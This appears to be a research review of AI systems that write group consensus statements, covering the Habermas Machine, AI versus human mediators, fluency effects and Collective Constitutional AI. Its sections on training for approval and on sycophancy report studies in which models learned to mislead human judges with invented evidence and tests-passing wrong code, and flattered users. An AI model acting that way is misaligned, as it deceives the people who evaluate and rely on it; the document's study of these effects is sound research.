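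One remedy they propose is to have another AI system criticise the statement, because people find more flaws in summaries with such help. The other is to split the task. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The tables would be grouped into ten clusters of ten, and the system would look for common ground among the tables in each cluster, then among the clusters. A resident could read the nine other opinions at her table, the ten table statements in her cluster and the ten cluster statements, which would total about 3,100 words if statements stayed at their usual length.

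This makes each step checkable, but losses can still add up. Suppose one person at each of a hundred tables holds the same minority view, and every table's statement leaves it out. The view has then disappeared before the second stage, and anyone comparing a cluster's statement with its ten table statements would find nothing missing. The most important check is therefore the first one, at each table, where a lone dissenter has to object.

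### Approval without participants

In the Habermas Machine, people eventually judge the text that predicted approval has selected. Some newer systems leave out that step.

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) apply predicted approval while the statement is being written. They prompt a language model with each person's opinion and treat the probability it gives each next word as a measure of that person's preference. A search procedure then looks for the sentence that does best for the least satisfied person, much like the rule that chose C.

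Blair and Larson score the results by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model (lower is better). For the least satisfied person, their best method averaged 2.87 on three questions, against 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine's statements. But the search used the scoring model's probabilities to write the winning text, and they note that the Habermas Machine may have scored badly because a different model wrote its statements.

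Probability also reflects fluency more than agreement, since ordinary phrasing is easy to predict whatever position it expresses. Blair and Larson compared the probabilities with real ratings from 42 people, who had each rated five statements about abortion. The correlation was "still somewhat low", although it rose as the model received more of each person's opinion.

In *Habermolt*, AI agents both write candidate statements and rank them for absent users. When a new statement arrives, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent next updates, so a statement can have rankings that no person or agent made. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted were more alike than those that followed an interview with the user on the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 such opinions opened with the same phrase. Agreement among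 these agents may partly reflect what language models tend to write about a topic.

The platform's evaluation shows that simulated preferences can depend heavily on which model produces them. Two language models judged, from each agent's profile and opinion, whether the agent would prefer a statement written to be specific or a standard summary. One judge picked the specific statement in 26% of the cases where it answered consistently, and the other in 87%. The evaluation didn't ask the users which they preferred, so it can't show which judge was closer.

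Asking people also shows whose preferences a model gets wrong. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so errors could repeatedly affect the same groups. Larger, more recent models are not necessarily more accurate either. In the Habermas Machine study, a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted participants' rankings less accurately than the small reward model trained on such rankings.

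A real participant can also change her mind on reading the statement, attach a condition, or refuse, and no prediction based on her earlier opinion captures these responses. Jarrett and colleagues (2025), whose work *Habermolt* summarises, propose that an AI representative is faithful if it leads to the same group outcome as the person would have. A representative could pass that test and still misreport the views of someone whose vote made no difference to the outcome.

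*Habermolt* lets users inspect and correct what their agents submit, and it sends them a weekly email with an action to review. Of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted opinions, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so the fact that they made no revisions doesn't show that they approved.

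## What the preference for AI over human mediators shows

People endorse the statements that the Habermas Machine selects more than randomly chosen drafts, but they might like a statement written by a person even more. Tessler and colleagues tested this with 439 people in 75 groups of six. They randomly chose one member of each group as mediator, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the AI's. The bonuses could add roughly 50% to a mediator's base pay.

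For each of a group's four questions, the human mediator and the Habermas Machine each wrote a statement, and the rest of the group compared the two. They preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. In a statistical model that accounts for each person making several choices, the AI's statement had a 57.5% probability of being preferred (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 61.4%), so luck is unlikely to explain the result. Members also agreed more strongly with the AI's statements (odds ratio 1.36) and rated their quality higher (odds ratio 1.54).

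At most 364 people compared the AI's statements with those of a human mediator. In their abstract, Tessler and colleagues write that participants preferred the AI's statements, and they give the number of participants as 5,734, but that is the total for all their experiments. The experiment with human mediators had 439 participants, 75 of whom were the mediators.

### How large the preference is

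Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's in 56 of every 100 choices, six more than the 50 expected if the two kinds of statement were equally appealing.

Researchers often express a difference like this in standard deviations, which measure how widely a set of scores is spread. Suppose the appeal of the human statements follows a bell curve, and the appeal of the AI's statements follows a curve of the same shape, shifted slightly upwards. The shift *d* that would make the AI win 56% of random pairings is

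d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.56) ≈ 0.2

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. By convention, psychologists call a difference of 0.2 small. The two curves overlap by more than 90%. Using the model's estimate of 57.5% instead gives a shift of about 0.27, and the ends of its interval give 0.12 and 0.41.

The odds ratios give a similar result. A ratio of 1.36 means that the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale are 36% higher for the AI's statement. If half the members would at least "agree" with the human mediator's statement, about 58% would at least "agree" with the AI's. The same calculation for quality gives about 61%.

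The share of choices also doesn't show how much people preferred the AI's statement. If everyone found it very slightly better, it would win 100% of the choices, but hardly anyone would miss it. If the AI had a 56% chance of winning each member's vote and members chose independently, it would win the majority in about 61% of five-person groups, and a volunteer picked at random would win in the other 39%.

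The average can also hide large differences between mediators. If the AI had tied with four in every five mediators and beaten the fifth by 80% to 20%, the overall result would still be 56%, but the experiment would mostly have shown that some volunteers write poor statements. Tessler and colleagues published their data, so a researcher could check how much the results varied, though each mediator's score would be imprecise because it would be based on only four statements.

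### The people it beat

Tessler and colleagues describe the human mediators as nonprofessional. The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine* calls them untrained, which fairly describes their background in mediation, although they were trained for this writing task.

The Habermas Machine had much more preparation than the human mediators. Its drafting model was trained on highly rated statements from 578 earlier groups, while a mediator had four attempts. The system also chose each statement from 16 drafts and finished within seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes. These are real advantages, and removing them would make little sense, but they mean the experiment compared a system specialized for the task with people who were new to it.

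That task left out much of what mediators do. The experiment had no critique round, so human mediators could not find out what people disliked about a statement and revise it, as they usually can when they talk to people. The 56% figure therefore comes from comparing first attempts at a written statement. The AI's statements improved when it received critiques, and human mediators might benefit from them more or less than the AI does.

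Newer studies have used similar opponents. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had human sellers argue online with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. GPT-5 mediated some disputes, crowd workers mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator's messages, as scored by another language model, while the crowd workers' messages had no significant effect. The AI mediator also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the crowd workers, one of whom said only that both sides "will have to make some compromises."

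Disputants walked away without a deal in 47% of the AI-mediated disputes, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human one. The differences weren't statistically significant, so they don't show that the crowd workers who mediated did harm, but they also give no evidence that the crowd workers helped people reach a deal. If they didn't help, doing better than them is a modest achievement for the AI. Tessler and colleagues' comparison had no equivalent baseline, such as the most popular of the members' own opinions, so it doesn't show how much the human mediators contributed.

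Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express emotion freely, so professionals might not consider it good work to calm a dispute quickly.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPT-4o facilitator with lay human facilitators in live discussions. Each of 281 five-person groups had ten minutes to choose the best of three fictional cities for a sporting event. The researchers had divided the facts so that each member's share pointed to the wrong city. Groups with the AI facilitator brought up about 2.5 more of the 30 facts than groups with a human one, but they did not choose better. Of the AI-facilitated groups, 23% picked the best city, compared with 30% of the human-facilitated groups and 31% of groups without any help, differences small enough to be chance.

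In every condition, participants rated their success and their group's productivity highly, with no meaningful differences between conditions, although most groups had chosen the wrong city. The task differs from writing a joint statement, but because it has a best answer by the researchers' scoring, it can reveal a gap between how well participants think they did and how well they actually did. People can be satisfied with a discussion that failed, and can fail to notice that one discussion drew out more information than another.

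None of these three studies used professional mediators, and Hale and Gratch note that high-stakes professional use would require testing against them. "Skilled mediator" is also ambiguous for a writing task. A family mediator is skilled mostly at managing conversations, so might write no better than a volunteer. A diplomat who regularly drafts joint communiqués could be much harder to outperform.

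For the result to support a claim about skilled mediators, researchers would need to recruit a good number of mediators with a record at this kind of work and let them ask questions and revise their statements. The AI should get the same critiques. Group members should judge the statements without knowing who wrote them, and the researchers should report results for each mediator as well as the average. Detecting a 56-to-44 split reliably takes roughly 540 independent choices, and more when the same groups choose repeatedly. Cost is not much of an obstacle. Alsobay and colleagues found that the middle half of 316 US meeting facilitators in an online directory charged $1,500 to $3,000 a day, so hiring thirty for a day would cost $45,000 to $90,000.

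Tessler and colleagues say in their summary that the system outperforms human mediators "on key dimensions", but in their discussion they write that the main opportunity is "not its potentially 'superhuman' mediation" but deliberation that is quick, fair and able to include many people. In a later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues write that human mediators are "competitive with the AI" in groups of up to five.

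For that purpose, the AI only has to match a lay person. The experiment is good evidence that it does, because even the low end of the interval, 53.5%, is above 50%. An organisation that would otherwise ask a volunteer to write the statement has a reasonable case for using the AI, whether or not a professional would do better.

### What outside raters noticed

Tessler and colleagues also asked 155 people from outside the groups to rate the statements on nine qualities, with five raters per statement. Their ratings may help explain why group members preferred the AI's text.

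| Quality | Result | Which reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | AI rated higher (p = 0.001) | Clarity favours fluent wording; informativeness counts against an empty text that people merely accept |
| Illogical | AI rated lower (p = 0.022) | Good reasoning |
| Captures the majority's view | AI rated higher (p = 0.037) | Acceptability, at least to most of the group |
| Represents the writer's own opinion | AI rated lower (p = 0.028) | Acceptability, since a text with no visible author is easier for a group to adopt |
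| Gives a fair summary of the opinions | No difference found | None; it gives no support to the idea that the AI won by representing people better |
| Includes the minority's view | No difference found | None, for the same reason |
| Polarising | No difference found | Counts weakly against acceptability, because softer positions should seem less polarising |

The results for clarity and informativeness are the most secure. Testing nine qualities at once makes it more likely that some will differ by chance, and only these two meet the p-value threshold of about 0.006 set by a strict correction (the Bonferroni method). The AI's statements were about 20 words longer on average than the human mediators', which may have made them seem more informative, though members still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length.

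The rating for logic matters most to the hopeful reading of approval, but it is fairly weak evidence. Nobody checked the statements' inferences one by one, and a reader who finds a paragraph easy to follow may well conclude that its argument is logical.

The human mediators' statements may have been rated as reflecting the writer's own opinion more because each mediator was an ordinary participant drawn at random. Someone with a firm view on the voting age, for example, may let it into the text without meaning to. But a language model's impersonal style could produce the same difference in ratings even if its statements were just as one-sided.

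In the one-page summary of their article, Tessler and colleagues list "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the AI higher. The detailed results don't support this in the most natural sense of fairness, because the raters saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions. The closest support is the rating for the writer's own opinion, but that concerns impartiality, and a statement can be impartial in tone and still leave out what two of the five members said. The statements may still have differed slightly in fairness, since 155 raters could miss a small difference.

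If acceptability alone explained the AI's advantage, the group members' own ratings should show a larger advantage for personal agreement than for quality. The advantage was larger for quality, which is more consistent with good reasoning or fluent wording as the explanation. However, the difference between the two odds ratios is small compared with their margins of error, so this is weak evidence.

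These ratings support fluency as an explanation slightly more than the alternatives, because the evidence is strongest for clarity. They don't rule out that the AI reasoned better, and some of its advantage may come from matching what most members already thought.

### Knowing that an AI wrote it

People might also choose between two statements based on who they believe wrote them. Participants in the main experiments knew that all the statements came from an algorithm. In the comparison with human mediators, only one statement in each pair came from an algorithm, and Tessler and colleagues do not specify in their article whether participants knew which one.

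Labeling a statement as AI-written could make participants more or less likely to prefer it. In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether people would judge identical statements differently if they believed that one came from a machine. Sætra worries that people who see the machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically, but also suggests that people may be less willing to endorse an offer from a machine than one from a person. According to MINT's summary, Cohen and Kugelberg's letter raises the concern that the system's perceived objectivity affected how participants evaluated it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some people may object on principle to a computer generating political ideas.

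Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, measured how people react to learning that an AI will help run a deliberation. They surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas to match the adult population. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three assigned at random to an AI and three to humans. After each one, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and what quality of deliberation they expected.

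Assigning a task to an AI lowered willingness to take part by 0.30 points and expected quality by 0.29, an effect Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call the "AI penalty". The penalty is about 0.15 standard deviations for willingness and 0.22 for quality, so the penalty for quality is about as large as the AI's advantage over the human mediators. The scales and populations differ too much to subtract one effect from the other, but a label with an effect of this size could plausibly cancel an advantage like the one Tessler and colleagues found, or create one if it worked in the AI's favour.

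People were particularly reluctant to have an AI summarise content or aggregate opinions, which is roughly what the Habermas Machine does. They didn't mind an AI checking facts, which the Habermas Machine cannot do. The penalty was larger among respondents who thought AI was riskier and smaller among those who saw more benefits in it.

The German and British results are compatible, because the German respondents read a description and never saw an AI's work. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experience might make people more supportive. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a study of Stanford's online deliberation platform. Participants rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one, including on whether opposing arguments were heard.

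The two experiments also compared the AI with different human mediators. Someone who reads that "a human" will summarise the discussion probably imagines a competent one. The British participants compared the AI's text with a paragraph by a volunteer who had a few minutes to write it. A person could easily reject an AI-run assembly because they imagine a professional running it instead, yet prefer the AI's statement to the volunteer's when shown both.

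Researchers could separate the effect of the text from that of the label by showing each statement to some groups as the work of an AI and to others as the work of a person, regardless of who wrote it. If members still preferred the AI's statements under either label, they would be responding to the text. If they preferred whichever statement carried the AI label, the 56% would reflect their trust in machines more than their view of the machine's writing.

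Even that experiment would miss people who stay away. Approval ratings come only from those who take part, and the AI penalty can deter people before they have read a statement. Suppose an organiser invites 100 residents to an AI-mediated assembly and the 30 most suspicious of AI decline. The other 70 could approve of every statement, giving a 100% approval rate that leaves out the 30 who declined. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that attitudes to AI could create a new divide in who takes part. An organiser could check for this by mentioning the AI in only half of the invitations, chosen at random, and comparing who accepts.

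## Whether approval follows content or wording

People may prefer a statement for its length as well as its label. In the comparison with human mediators, the AI's statements averaged 125.9 words and the mediators' 105, although Tessler and colleagues had used several pilot tests to find ways of getting the mediators to write longer statements. Length affected how members ranked the statements and rated them for agreement and quality.

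The article reports that, after controlling for length, the AI's advantage remained only for endorsement, so its advantages in ranking and quality may have shrunk or disappeared. The 56% figure comes from rankings, so it is unclear how much of it would remain after controlling for length.

To control for length, a researcher estimates how much ratings rise with each extra word, then checks whether the AI's advantage is larger than its extra words would predict. If ratings rose by 0.05 points for every ten extra words, the control would subtract about 0.1 points from the AI's advantage to account for its 21 extra words.

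Controlling for length does not control for fluency, because two texts of equal length can differ greatly in how easily they read. For example, "We believe that the voting age should stay at 18 until schools teach civics better" and "Until civics teaching in schools is better, at 18 is where voting age should stay" both have 15 words, but the first is easier to read.

Controlling for length can also remove too much. A statement that includes a fifth member's worry is longer because of it, and if members like the statement for that reason, the control attributes part of a real difference in content to length. Dong and colleagues, however, did not control for length, so it could explain some of the weaker agreement they found with vaguer Habermas Machine statements.

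Since the ratings are public, a researcher could add a readability score to the analysis. But most such scores are based on syllable counts and words per sentence, so they would not measure whether a paragraph gives its reasons in an order a reader can follow.

### People the system left out

Bakker and colleagues tested whether content affects approval by having their 2022 system write some statements from the opinions of only three or four members of a five-person group. All five members then rated the statement without knowing whose opinions the system had used. Members whose opinions it had left out agreed with the statement less, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73).

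Everyone in a group read the same statement, so better prose can't explain the gap in approval between the two sets of members. If the statement had pleased people regardless of what they had written, both sets would have approved of it equally.

The gap probably understates how much people care about being represented. On about half of the questions, everyone in the group started on the same side, so a statement written from four members' opinions would usually suit the fifth too. Someone alone in her view would presumably lose more by being left out.

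People the system had left out rated quality only 0.10 points lower, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.25, and the difference between the effects on agreement and quality was statistically significant. Bakker and colleagues had worried that people might use "quality" as another word for agreement, and this result suggests that they mostly didn't. But the quality ratings could reflect either the soundness of an argument or the smoothness of its prose, since both stay the same no matter who reads it.

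### What critiques changed

The critique round provides similar evidence for the later system. Participants chose the revised statements 64 to 68% of the time, and this preference remained significant after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length.

Members' effort in writing critiques is unlikely to explain the original result. In the experiment where only one version of the system received the critiques, members had made the same effort before seeing either version's statements, and they still preferred the statements that used the critiques. The estimated effect was 0.34. If that figure is in log-odds, the usual unit for such models, a statement that used the critiques had about a 58% chance of ranking above one that didn't. That is lower than the original 64 to 68%, so effort or order may have contributed to that result, although the two experiments asked for different kinds of judgment.

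One model wrote both kinds of statement, so they were probably about equally fluent. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of content, because a critique can be about wording. A member who complained that the first statement was long-winded may have preferred a shorter one with the same content.

Tessler and colleagues also used their numerical representations of meaning to measure how the position of the text changed. For each question, they drew a line from a short text that rejected the proposal to one that supported it and located every opinion and statement along that line. They then estimated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce a group statement's position.

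The minority's weight in the mixture rose from 0.29, its average share of members, to 0.36 after the critiques. If majority opinions sit at +1 on the line and minority opinions at −1, the first weight puts a statement at

0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42

and the second puts it at

0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28

The revision is still on the majority's side, but it has moved modestly towards the minority. The measure is fairly rough, with a correlation of 0.64 between an opinion's place on the line and the position its writer had reported.

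The majority seems to have accepted this move. Suppose 29% of members were in the minority and all of them chose the revised statement. For the revision to receive 66% of choices overall, about 52% of the majority would also have had to choose it, and more if some of the minority didn't. This estimate is approximate because the 66% also includes groups that never disagreed.

These experiments are good evidence that approval depends on whose concerns a statement includes, but much weaker evidence that it depends on the statement's reasoning. In the voting-age group, the member who doubts that sixteen-year-olds are ready to vote may raise her rating because the statement now mentions her doubt, whether or not it offers an answer.

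### Easy reading

Psychologists call the ease of reading a text "processing fluency." They explain its influence on judgment by saying that people notice the ease but often misjudge its source. A claim that is easy to read can therefore seem truer or better argued than the same claim in awkward words.

Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh showed in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)* (2000) that rhyme can make a saying seem more accurate. They asked people how accurately some unfamiliar sayings described human behaviour. People judged rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", to be more accurate than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The advantage shrank when the researchers warned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. The quality question in the Habermas Machine experiments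 already tells people to set aside their own opinions, and it could include a similar warning about wording.

Some results from the 2022 system suggest that general writing quality increased agreement with group statements. Fine-tuning on quality ratings alone raised agreement more than selecting statements for predicted agreement did. Better prose is one possible explanation, but the model may also have learned to combine several opinions into one position, which is a matter of content.

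Bakker and colleagues also compared the system's statements with participants' own opinions. In groups of four, each member rated three statements by the system and the three other members' opinions. Members gave the system's statements a higher average rating 78% of the time, and rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time. The comparison favours the system, since participants had not written their opinions to win agreement.

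The preference for each member's favourite statements from the system was about as strong on less divisive questions (63%) as on more divisive ones (66%), and the margins of error overlap. If people had preferred the statements mainly as compromises, the preference should have been much stronger where the group was divided. The result is consistent with people preferring the system's writing, though a statement that combines several people's reasons may also be more informative than any one opinion.

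The AI's most secure advantage with outside raters was clarity, but a text can sound clear without being clear. Dong and colleagues built a set of 20 policies in which decisive-sounding language did not match how far people would agree on what the policy allowed. When they asked a language model to rate the policies' ambiguity directly, it ranked them in nearly the reverse of the intended order. The set was designed to expose this weakness and the judge was a model, so the result doesn't show that human raters make the same mistake. It does show why a clarity rating is weaker evidence than asking readers what a statement would commit them to.

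### Poems by ChatGPT

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, compared ChatGPT's poems with those of well-known poets, who are far more accomplished writers than the volunteer mediators. In 16,340 judgments, non-expert readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They judged the AI's poems to be human-written more often than the poets' poems.

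In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the researchers told one group that the poems were by humans, another that they were by AI, and the rest nothing. People who believed that an AI had written the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had actually written them. Those who had been told nothing preferred the AI's poems.

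According to Smithsonian Magazine, the researchers' best guess is that the AI's poems were more straightforward and easier to understand. The computer scientist Ernest Davis was unimpressed by the poems and wrote a reply titled *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Both could be right, since a reader with little experience of poetry may enjoy a banal poem because it is easy to understand.

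The result applies only partly to group statements. Readers of these statements can also prefer AI text without knowing its source, and a label can push their ratings the other way. But a poet may make a poem difficult on purpose, while difficulty in a joint statement is a fault, so a member who prefers the easier of two statements may have good reason to. The poems also differed in subject and ideas, not only in wording, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of fluency.

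### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on predicted human approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model so that its answers score higher on a reward model, which predicts that approval. They trained small language models this way on two tasks that have right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

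Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged whether the outputs were correct. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
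| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. When these models were wrong, they misled people far less often.

Fluency explains only some of the rise in approval. Approval rose because the outputs met the checks people used, whether or not they read well. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, which probably made the arguments easier to follow, but they also presented invented or selective evidence more convincingly. Their wrong programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic, yet people accepted more of them because the programs passed the simple tests people tried.

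The risk that members approve of a group statement for its wording rather than its content depends on what they can check. Each member knows her own opinion and can tell in a few seconds whether the statement includes it. In a round of about 15 minutes, she can't easily tell whether a figure about turnout among sixteen-year-olds is real, or whether the conclusion follows from the reasons. Quality ratings are therefore more exposed to this risk than endorsement ratings.

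The Habermas Machine's designers also did not use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score. That should reduce the risk of over-optimization, but nobody can tell from approval ratings by how much.

### Answers that take the reader's side

People also approve of being told they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much.

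In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in a quarrel where online commenters had judged them in the wrong. Each read a reply from GPT-4o that either took their side or disagreed with them. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the critical replies in the style of the supportive ones, so the two differed in verdict and argument but not much in polish. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or opposed them.

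In both experiments, people rated the quality of the supportive AI's answers about 9% higher. This is an effect of content, and a discouraging one, because the preferred answers also left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In the live experiment, the researchers had instructed the other AI to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may be due more to people disliking being scolded than to their enjoying flattery.

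People used words such as *objective* and *fair* to describe the flattering AI about as often as they did for the critical one. A survey question about fairness could therefore fail to detect that a system had simply told people what they wanted to hear.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed opinions with one of four versions of an AI: an objective one, an unmodified one and two that flattered users to different degrees. They gave the objective version an average of 3.66 for respect and the most flattering version 4.47. They also rated the objective version significantly lower than the unmodified one, so they penalised objectivity even when the alternative had not been made to flatter them. The odds of a person losing confidence were about five times as high with the objective version as with the unmodified one, though the overall test for this effect was borderline.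 An AI that gives people reasons to doubt themselves may be useful in deliberation and still receive worse ratings.

Open flattery can lower approval. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies to personal and workplace conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Readers rated neutral or mildly affirming replies higher than critical ones, but ratings fell when replies became openly sycophantic, because readers noticed the excessive praise and were put off by it.

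When five people disagree, a group statement can't endorse all their views, but it can describe each person's concern as understandable with little objection from the others. An example of this mild affirmation is "There are fair doubts about whether sixteen-year-olds are ready to vote." Ratings peaked at roughly that level of affirmation. Such a sentence may accurately describe the group's common ground, but members could like it because they feel kindly treated, rather than because it is smoothly written or well reasoned.

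### Why both can be true

The evidence for content and the evidence for wording come from different comparisons. As a simplification, suppose the difference in approval between two statements is

*a* × (difference in content) + *b* × (difference in fluency)

where *a* and *b* are how much readers care about each. If one model writes both statements, the difference in fluency is probably small, so content decides the result even if *b* is large. When an AI and a volunteer write the statements, both differences may be large.

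Suppose readers give equal weight to content and fluency, so that *a* and *b* are both 1. Two AI drafts score 5 and 4 for how well their content suits the group, and both score 2 for fluency. The first draft wins by one point, entirely because of its content. In a second experiment, an AI statement and a volunteer's statement both score 4.5 for content, but the AI statement scores 2 for fluency and the volunteer's scores 1.5. The AI statement wins by half a point, entirely because of its fluency. The same readers would seem to care only about content when comparing the two AI drafts and only about wording when comparing the AI statement with the volunteer's, even though they weighted both equally each time.

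The experiments on omitted opinions and critiques therefore can't explain why people preferred the AI's statements to the human mediators'. A taste for fluent prose, in turn, doesn't explain why people agreed less with statements that left out their opinions. But the effects of content and wording aren't fully separated. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how the Habermas Machine's candidate statements vary in wording as well as in how they combine opinions, so some of the benefit of choosing among them could come from picking the better-written draft.

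### Four versions of one statement

An experiment could separate the effects of content and wording by varying them independently. For each question, researchers would list the positions, reasons and qualifications in the AI's statement and in the human mediator's. Writers would then express each list in both AI wording and human wording, producing four versions.

Rewriting can itself improve or damage a text, so researchers should rewrite all four versions, including the two whose content and wording come from the same source. Independent checkers would compare each version with its list of points and reject any that had added or dropped one. The researchers would also match the versions for length.

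Members of the original group would have to rate the results, because only they can say whether they agree. Ideally each member would rate one version per question, so that nobody would notice that two versions had the same content. Members should not know who wrote each version, because labels affected the poetry ratings and because Cohen and Kugelberg, as MINT summarises them, are concerned that people may see AI as objective. Hiding the source seems feasible. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people compared moral passages by humans and by an AI without knowing the source. When the researchers asked who had written the passages, only seven participants (2.5%) suspected a non-human author.

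Suppose the AI's content has better reasons and a position that suits more members. The three readings of approval then predict:

| Version | If approval tracks good reasoning | If it tracks mere acceptability | If it tracks fluent wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI content, AI wording | High | High | High |
| AI content, human wording | High | High | Low |
| Human content, AI wording | Low | Low | High |
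| Human content, human wording | Low | Low | Low |

Good reasoning and an acceptable position are both matters of content, so they predict the same pattern of approval. To tell them apart, the researchers could have outside experts grade the reasons on each list beforehand, and separately measure how close each position is to the members' own. If approval depends on reasoning, the AI's content should get the most approval where its reasons are better, even when its position is no closer to the group's. A more direct test would be to remove the reasons from some versions and keep the position.

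Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose the four versions, in the order of the table, had average ratings of 5.6, 5.2, 5.5 and 5.1. AI wording would then add 0.4 points with either content, and AI content would add 0.1 points with either wording, so wording would account for most of the AI's advantage. Content and wording could also interact. Polished wording might raise the rating of a strong argument but not a weak one, and then no single number would describe the effect of wording.

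The experiment would need more people than the original comparison. If content and wording each accounted for half of a 56-to-44 preference, each alone would produce a preference of about 53 to 47. Reliably detecting a preference that small takes about 2,200 independent choices, four times as many as detecting the 56-to-44 preference.

It is also hard to change wording without changing meaning. "The change should wait for better civic education" and "the change could wait for better civic education" differ by one word, but a supporter of votes at 16 might accept only the second. The checkers would have to treat such words as content. Otherwise, researchers would attribute the effect of a softer commitment to fluency.

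Even if wording clearly affects approval, members may not be making a mistake. Clearer prose may help them understand what they are being asked to endorse, which is a good reason to prefer it. The researchers could test members' understanding by asking each of them what the statement would and would not commit the group to. If AI wording improved both these answers and the ratings, members would be favoring a statement that was easier to understand. If only the ratings rose, the wording would have made the statement more appealing without making it better understood.

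The answer would also affect how an organisation uses these systems. If most of the advantage comes from wording, a volunteer could decide what the statement should contain and an AI could edit the prose, leaving a person to judge what the common ground is. If it comes from content, an AI editor would add little, and the organisation would have a stronger reason to let the AI propose the common ground.

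## Approval of principles in Collective Constitutional AI, and the problem of vague statements

A rule for a chatbot matters only through the replies the chatbot later gives, so people who approve the rule have not seen the finished product, unlike a group that approves a statement about the voting age. In Collective Constitutional AI, several steps separated the rules from the replies, and the public took part only in the first step.

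### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Huang and colleagues chose their 1,002 participants to match the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read and talked about generative AI, because pilots without this filter had attracted more junk. Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own.

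Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or impossible for a chatbot to follow, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because training a chatbot on principles can't give it a way to report anything.

Polis sorts voters into opinion groups according to how similarly they vote. Here it found two, so the group-aware consensus for a statement *s* was:

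GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*)

Each further group would add another factor. The exact cut-off for the constitution was 0.723.

| Estimated agreement | Score | Above the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| 86% in each of two groups | 0.74 | Yes |
| 99% in one group, 74% in the other | 0.73 | Yes |
| 95% in one group, 60% in the other | 0.57 | No |
| 90% in each of two groups | 0.81 | Yes |
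| 90% in each of five groups | 0.59 | No |

A statement that is equally popular in both groups needs about 85% agreement in each. If one group is 95% in favour and the other 60%, the statement fails, even though about 83% of all participants might agree with it. (That figure assumes that the larger group was about twice the size of the smaller. The published sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than 1,002, so the ratio is only approximate.)

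With five groups, a statement would need about 94% agreement in each to reach the same score, so one that 90% of every group supports could pass or fail depending on how many groups the software divides the voters into.

Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on the number of ideas in the constitution that Anthropic already used for its Claude models, not on a judgment about how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, then took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, so that the two lists would be comparable and the training would work without changes. The median statement scored 0.70, so slightly fewer than half got in. If Anthropic's list had been shorter, the public's principles would have needed more agreement to get in.

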